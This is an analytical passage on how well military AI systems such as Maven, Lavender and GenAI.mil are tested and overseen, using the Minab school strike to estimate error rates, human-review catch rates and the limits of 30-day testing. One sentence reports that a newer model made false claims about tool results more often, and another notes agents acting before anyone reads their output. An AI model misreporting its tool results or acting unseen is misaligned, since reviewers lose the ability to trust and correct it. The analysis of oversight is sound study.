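Semafor notes that, before the strike, public sources already showed a school at the site and satellite images showed the new walls and entrance. Checking the first day's 1,000 targets against public maps and recent images would have had a good chance of finding the school. Testing Maven on sites with accurate records would not have revealed the problem, even with millions of trials, because the software could pass every trial and still recommend the school as a target.

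People found out about this failure much faster than about most of those in the previous section, because so many children died. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of Bloomberg's report, says that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. But more than 120 days after the strike, the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings of its investigation, according to AP (2026).

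### What part AI played

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so every account of its findings depends on leaks. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the inquiry until after the November elections. Eight days later, according to EconoTimes, the Pentagon had still not announced a release date.

Leaked accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the error. In March, officials told The New York Times that the strike probably resulted from a common kind of human error and that new technology was an unlikely cause. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error, and Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. But Bloomberg later reported that over-reliance on Maven contributed to the error, along with faulty intelligence and old images. The headline of the French summary overstates the findings it summarises by presenting Palantir's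 AI as the origin of the strike.

These accounts mostly agree that the record was wrong before Maven used it. They disagree about whether Maven made it more likely that somebody would act on the wrong record. Maven could have done so by producing the list faster than people could check it, or by making an old entry look as reliable as a new one. But planners working by hand might have used the same record and chosen the same target.

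The military could help settle this with an experiment. It could take 100 sites known to have changed from military to civilian use, mix their old records with accurate ones, and ask some teams to prepare target lists with Maven and others without it. If teams without Maven selected 20 of the 100 sites and teams with Maven selected 40, the software would have doubled the risk. If both selected 20, Maven would have added no risk per target, though teams working faster would still make more errors a day.

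The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes that a person made the final decision to attack. His view fits Bloomberg's account, in which Maven informed a human decision and did not order the strike. A human decision would not rule out an AI failure, because a recommendation to bomb a school is a failure if somebody acts on it, even if the program worked as designed and the fault lay in the data.

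### One known error in 13,000 strikes

An error rate of 0.008% for the targeting process, calculated by dividing one school by 13,000 strikes, is almost meaningless because it assumes that investigators examined every strike and found no other errors.

Even if they had, a single event would be compatible with a wide range of rates, from one in 2,300 to one in 500,000. The share of errors that become known matters more:

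| Share of wrong strikes that become known | Implied number of wrong strikes | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 in 130 |

The share is probably well below 100%. AP called Minab the deadliest reported strike of the war, and journalists had videos, satellite images and many witnesses. If a missile had destroyed an empty warehouse because of an equally old record, there would have been no victims and little reason to investigate. A single death in a remote place might also go unexplained.

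The denominator is also wrong, because this kind of error can happen only at a site whose use has changed since its record was last updated. If one strike in 100 was on such a site, there were 130 opportunities for the error, and the known rate is at least one in 130. If it was one strike in 1,000, there were 13 opportunities, and the rate is at least one in 13. As with Waymo's cars and school buses, the risk in the dangerous situation can be high even when the average over all decisions looks tiny.

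The military could estimate the real error rate without waiting for reports by drawing a random sample of strikes and having people who did not plan them check what was at each site, using new images and local sources. If a sample of 300 strikes contained no errors, the upper bound on the rate would be 1%, or 130 strikes in the whole campaign. That bound is weak, but it would be based on measurement, unlike the figure of one in 13,000.

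### Lavender and an error rate of one in ten

Some failures of military AI systems are common. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously, said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that a manual check of several hundred of them had found it to be right about 90% of the time.

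If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Ordinary random sampling can find a failure this common. A random sample of 29 names has a 95% chance of including at least one person listed by mistake, and a sample of 300 would narrow the estimate of the rate to between about 7% and 14%.

The Israeli army rejected this account and said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The army has not released data that would let outsiders calculate an error rate, so the officers are the only source for the 10% figure. The figure also depends on how the checkers defined a militant, since a looser definition would count some of the errors as correct.

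The people who approved the Minab strike apparently did not know that the record was wrong. In Gaza, by the officers' account, commanders knew that about one in ten of Lavender's names was wrong and approved the system's use anyway. If the officers are right, better tests could not have prevented Lavender's errors, because the error rate had already been measured and commanders had accepted it.

The officers also said that they often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. This check could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a man who had no connection to any armed group.

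### How much human approval helps

Human approval was part of the process in the Tornado shootdown and, by most accounts, at Minab. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that it may not be enough to keep AI-assisted decisions under control. How much it helps depends on three quantities:

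share of errors caught = a × v × c

Here a is the share of recommendations the reviewer actually examines, v is the share of errors visible in the reviewer's information, and c is the share of visible errors the reviewer notices. Trust in the system lowers a, faulty data lowers v, and time pressure lowers both a and c.

If ten targets on a list of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong, a reviewer who examines every target, has good information and notices 90% of errors will leave one wrong target on the list. If the reviewer examines only half of the targets, and only four of the ten errors are visible in the available data, the share caught falls to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 18%. About eight wrong targets then remain, even though someone has approved every target on the list.

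According to the formula, information that made every error visible would help most, raising the share caught from 18% to 45%. Examining every target would raise it to 36%, and making the reviewer perfect at noticing visible errors would raise it only to 20%. Examining every target with information that made every error visible would raise it to 90%.

These values are invented, and the real ones for Maven are not public, but the time available for review can be calculated from the number of targets. At 1,000 targets a day, one person working around the clock would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty people sharing the work around the clock would have about 29 minutes. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Maven according to which the program can now produce 5,000 targets in a day. At that rate, the same twenty people would have less than six minutes for each.

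### Reviewers with the same faulty data

A second reviewer seems an obvious remedy, and it works well if the two make independent mistakes. It does very little if they both rely on the same record. The following table uses the same list, with ten wrong targets, and assumes that reviewers now examine every target:

| Review | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| One reviewer who catches 90% | 1 |
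| Two such reviewers with independent mistakes | 0.1 |
| One reviewer, when six of the ten errors are invisible in the record | 6.4 |
| Two reviewers with that same record | 6.04 |
| One reviewer with that record, then one with new information who catches 80% | 1.3 |

Adding a second careful reviewer who has the same record removes about a third of an error, while using a less careful reviewer who has new information instead removes about five errors. In the Minab case, the reviewers seem to have had the same record. Semafor reports that reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Additional reviewers with the same information would have had no more reason to doubt it.

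A human check succeeded on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. According to Scharre, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov could not inspect the sky himself, but he used knowledge of nuclear strategy that the software did not take into account.

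A useful reviewer of targets would likewise start with a different source, such as a recent image, a public map or somebody who knows the town, and only then look at the system's recommendation. This takes longer than rereading the same file. If each target takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or about 63 people working one eight-hour shift each. That is a small fraction of Maven's users, who number more than 100,000 according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), though few of them are likely to have the right training.

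### Why rare errors are harder for people to catch

As a system improves, its reviewers get less practice at spotting errors. Suppose a reviewer examines 50 targets a day. If one in 100 is wrong, the reviewer will see an error every two days on average and learn to expect them. If one in 10,000 is wrong, the average rises to 200 days, and the reviewer has an 83% chance of seeing no errors in a 38-day campaign. A reviewer who sees none will have reason to think that checking is a waste of time.

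Reviewers' objections, like a monitor's alarms, also become less reliable as wrong targets become rarer. If reviewers object to 90% of wrong targets and 5% of correct ones, about 15% of their objections will be right when 1% of targets are wrong. When only one target in 10,000 is wrong, about one objection in 560 will be right. Commanders under pressure may then start ignoring objections, and reviewers may stop raising them.

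Psychologists call the resulting habit of accepting a machine's answer without question *automation bias*. Hawley saw it in Patriot crews, and argues that long periods of good performance make people complacent. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. His evidence comes from decades of work with one weapon, not a controlled experiment, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than for any particular value of a or c.

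Armed forces could measure those values by planting errors. If trainers added 100 outdated sites to practice lists and reviewers caught 60, the reviewers' true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. Planted errors would also give reviewers regular practice at catching errors, which they almost never see in real work. The planted errors would have to stay out of lists for live operations, because one that everybody missed could become a real target.

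Teams would have to check practice lists as quickly as they would check targets in a real campaign. A team that catches 90% of errors with half an hour for each target may catch far fewer with two minutes. The result from the slower test would then give commanders false confidence in the safeguard during a campaign, when they depend on it most.

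## How the US military tests its AI systems

A person who has only minutes to approve a target must rely largely on what testers learned about the software beforehand. The Pentagon has detailed rules for testing autonomous weapons, but its AI strategy has put speed first since January 2026, and two of the offices that oversee testing are understaffed.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The 2023 version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Developers must test each weapon in realistic conditions,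 including against an enemy who adapts. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before troops receive it. If engineers change the weapon after its operational test, they must check that the change hasn't weakened its safety features.

The directive requires developers to minimise failures that could lead to unintended attacks, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate. Testers therefore can't use it to work out how many trials they need.

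It also covers only weapons, so it leaves out software that advises people. Maven recommends targets and a person approves them, so it isn't an autonomous weapon under this definition. A chatbot that summarises intelligence isn't one either. An error in Maven or the chatbot could still contribute to a wrong strike.

### The push for speed

In January 2026, the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy that calls for giving its staff the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't set by statute. It may therefore be able to waive parts of Directive 3000.09, which is department policy. The strategy doesn't mention the directive.

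At least one product took much longer than 30 days. On 9 February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models. *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) says the plan in June was to launch it in early July. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that it arrived on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement, following months of security testing. A first installation probably takes longer than a later update, so this delay doesn't show that the 30-day goal is unrealistic. A long security test also doesn't necessarily reveal much about rare wrong answers, because its main purpose is to prevent leaks and intrusions.

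President Trump issued further orders on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), known as Memorandum 11. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. By early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version, which would leave the 2023 version in force.

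Memorandum 11 also requires standard AI testing methods within 120 days, and plans for an AI test range if money is available. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", but gives no acceptable failure rate. It defines "AI incident response", which includes dealing with accidental malfunctions, but never uses the term again. The public text therefore creates no duty to count or report failures, though a classified annex may.

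Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum doesn't name an office responsible for making sure that AI systems are reliable, or direct any money to that work. This is a fair criticism of how it handles the testing itself, but the memorandum does assign the writing of test methods to the Director of National Intelligence and to the defense secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency.

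### Who oversees the tests

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian positions cut from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. In his memo, he projected savings of $300 million a year and said the changes would make the armed forces more effective. The office had 173 weapon programs on its oversight list that year, so the order raised the number of programs per civilian position from 1.4 to 5.8. Staffing has since partly recovered.

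The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). DOT&E staff told the auditors that they now oversaw more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought weapons had become more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Their warnings are informed judgments rather than a count of defective weapons.

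The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office has a Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. By February 2026, the division had filled three of its ten authorised positions, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the October 2026 audit behind these figures, counts 378 reported uses of AI across the department. The armed services and agencies put the policy into practice, so the division doesn't have to test all of these systems itself. The department's Responsible AI council, where the services could discuss problems, didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said they had difficulties during that time that collaboration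 could have eased.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Seven said that somebody would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know. Four said their offices had not identified any operational risks. GAO warns that these ten cases can't represent the whole department. Even if they were a random sample, the share of systems with uncertain monitoring could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The survey took place in summer 2025, before the new strategy, so it doesn't show whether faster adoption has made monitoring better or worse.

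### Failures in everyday use

Much of the military's AI use is office work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the example of a report to Congress that AI can draft in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). At that speed, staff could spend 20 hours checking the draft and still save 175 hours.

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025. Michael said that the department had only 80,000 AI users that month, while the platform had 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). In September, more than two million people used it in a single week, according to Graham (2026).

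A number of users isn't enough to estimate the number of failures, but the Pentagon has also published a number of prompts. By May, GenAI.mil had processed more than 57 million, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). The platform's real error rate isn't public, so the rates in this table are assumptions:

| Assumed error rate per prompt | Expected failures in 57 million prompts |
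|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 57,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 570 |
| 1 in a million | 57 |

Users sent an average of roughly 350,000 prompts a day over those first months, so a failure rate of one in 100,000 would mean three or four failures a day. The current number is probably higher. Harper (2026) reports that GenAI.mil has about half a million "power users". If each of them sent 20 prompts a day, they would send ten million in total, and the same failure rate would produce 100 failures a day.

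Most of these failures would probably be harmless, such as a wrong date that somebody corrects. But counting prompts understates how many decisions agents make. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that staff had created 100,000 agents on the platform by April. An agent that takes 50 steps in response to one prompt has 50 chances to fail, and some of those steps may change a file or send a message before anybody reads the result.

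### What a 30-day test can show

The value of a 30-day test depends on how quickly testers can check each answer. Suppose 20 analysts each spend eight hours a day checking a new model's target recommendations against recent images and local sources. At half an hour per recommendation, they could check 9,600 in 30 days without a day off. For office tasks with answers that software can check, testers might check 100,000 a day.

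If neither test finds a failure, the rule of three gives these upper bounds:

| | Target recommendations | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in 30 days | 9,600 | 3 million |
| Upper bound on the error rate | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in a million |
| Decisions in real use | 38,000 | 57 million |
| Expected failures at the upper bound | 12 | 57 |

The 38,000 assumes that the air campaign against Iran kept up its first day's pace of about 1,000 targets for all 38 days. The test result is consistent with zero to 12 wrong recommendations, or with zero to four wrong strikes if the 13,000 strikes are counted instead.

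To show that a model would average no more than one wrong recommendation in such a campaign, the analysts would need 114,000 trials without a failure, which would take almost a year. If a new model arrived every month, almost a dozen would have arrived before the analysts finished testing the first.

The analysts may also have several models to test at once. In May, the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies with access to its most secret networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. If each company released a new model every two months, the analysts would have four models to test each month and could run only 2,400 trials on each. The upper bound would rise to one in 800, which would allow about 48 wrong recommendations in the same campaign.

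Hiring more analysts would lower these upper bounds, but not enough to make very low rates measurable. Doubling the number of analysts would halve the bound. Reaching a bound of one in a million within 30 days would take 6,250 analysts for each model.

A short test is much better at finding common failures than rare ones. If a model gets one recommendation in 100 wrong, the analysts have a 95% chance of seeing an error within their first 300 trials, which take less than a day. Thirty days of testing is therefore enough to reject a bad model, but not to show that a good one is safe enough for a large campaign.

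### Whether real use is the best test

Officials argue that waiting is dangerous too. The strategy tells staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". According to Air University, Hegseth has called barriers in testing and other areas "operational risks". GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Michael as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Memorandum 11 also presents AI as a way to protect troops and reduce harm to civilians, and if it does both, fielding it slowly leads to more deaths.

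The strategy also treats use in the field as the best measure of success. Troops try a system, give feedback within days, and soon receive an improved version. This has a statistical advantage, because the inputs come from actual work and no laboratory test is likely to match 57 million prompts. But it works only if people notice and report failures.

How soon they notice largely determines whether early fielding is worth the risk. Suppose that, in a long campaign with 1,000 recommendations a day, the old model gets one in 1,000 wrong, and a full test of its replacement would take 60 days. If the new model makes half as many errors, fielding it immediately avoids 30 errors during those 60 days. If it makes twice as many, it adds one error a day until somebody notices and brings back the old model. If the test would catch every worse model, fielding the new one immediately leads to fewer errors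 on average under these conditions:

| Time until somebody notices that the model is worse | Extra errors if it is worse | Early fielding is better if the chance of a worse model is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 97% |
| 60 days | 60 | 33% |
| 180 days | 180 | 14% |

The officials' argument is therefore strongest for work in which people see mistakes quickly, such as drafting a memo, and much weaker for targeting, where a wrong strike may never come to light. The strategy's own measures may not reveal this difference, so a popular system with rare, severe failures could look like a success. The strategy calls for figures on speed, usage and effects on missions, and funding decisions will depend mainly on the last two. An error rate could count as an effect on a mission, but the strategy doesn't call for one.

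Critics focus on how often the models change. Kane and Chaudhry write that this makes "test now, deploy forever" obsolete, and that rushed evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because troops will avoid a system whose weaknesses nobody has identified. They also cite a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark's questions didn't come from real work, so those figures are a poor guide to military use, but the argument about changing models doesn't depend on them.

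OpenAI's measurements support that argument. GPT-5.4 asked for needless confirmation less often than GPT-5.2 but made false claims about tool results far more often. A newer model can therefore be better overall but worse in the one respect that matters for a particular job.

Earlier tests can still be useful after an update. Zhao and colleagues' calculation for self-driving cars showed that an assessor who is almost certain an update is no worse needs much less new testing than the original took, though a less confident assessor may need more. Whether the Pentagon can reuse old results depends on how well its testers understand each change, and outside developers make most of them.

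Testers could get some of the benefits of field use without the danger by running a new model alongside the old one on real requests, with nobody acting on the new model's answers. They would check the cases where the two disagree. If the models disagreed on 2% of 1,000 recommendations a day, each of the 20 analysts would have one case to examine, which would take half an hour. This comparison wouldn't reveal errors that both models make, such as trusting the same outdated record.

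### New targeting checks after Minab

Central Command, which ran the campaign against Iran, has reportedly changed how it checks targets since the strike on the school in Minab. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, point out inconsistencies, and help analysts decide whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more public information and follow stricter procedures for reviewing planned targets.

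These changes address the most likely cause of the Minab strike, because public sources already showed a school there. An automated check can also save time. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets have outdated records, and the check catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag about 58 targets, eight correctly. At half an hour each, analysts can examine the flagged targets in 29 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. The check will miss the other two outdated records, and analysts may not look at them again if they assume that records without a flag are correct.

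Maven still can't correct the military's official databases. If an analyst removes a site from one list but nobody updates the database, the site can appear on the next list. If this happens ten times and the check has an independent 80% chance of catching the site each time, there is an 89% chance that the site will get past the check at least once. The lost correction at Minab suggests that better detection won't prevent a similar failure unless corrections reach every system that uses the record.

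The check's real error rates aren't public, and neither is the number of targets it has examined. Central Command could measure how often the check misses outdated records by running it on old records of sites that have since changed from military to civilian use. Minab would be a poor test case, because the developers knew about it when they made the changes. If the check flagged all of 300 other sites, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 1%. Twenty analysts could confirm the current use of those 300 sites in a day, so even a 30-day deadline leaves time for this test after every update.
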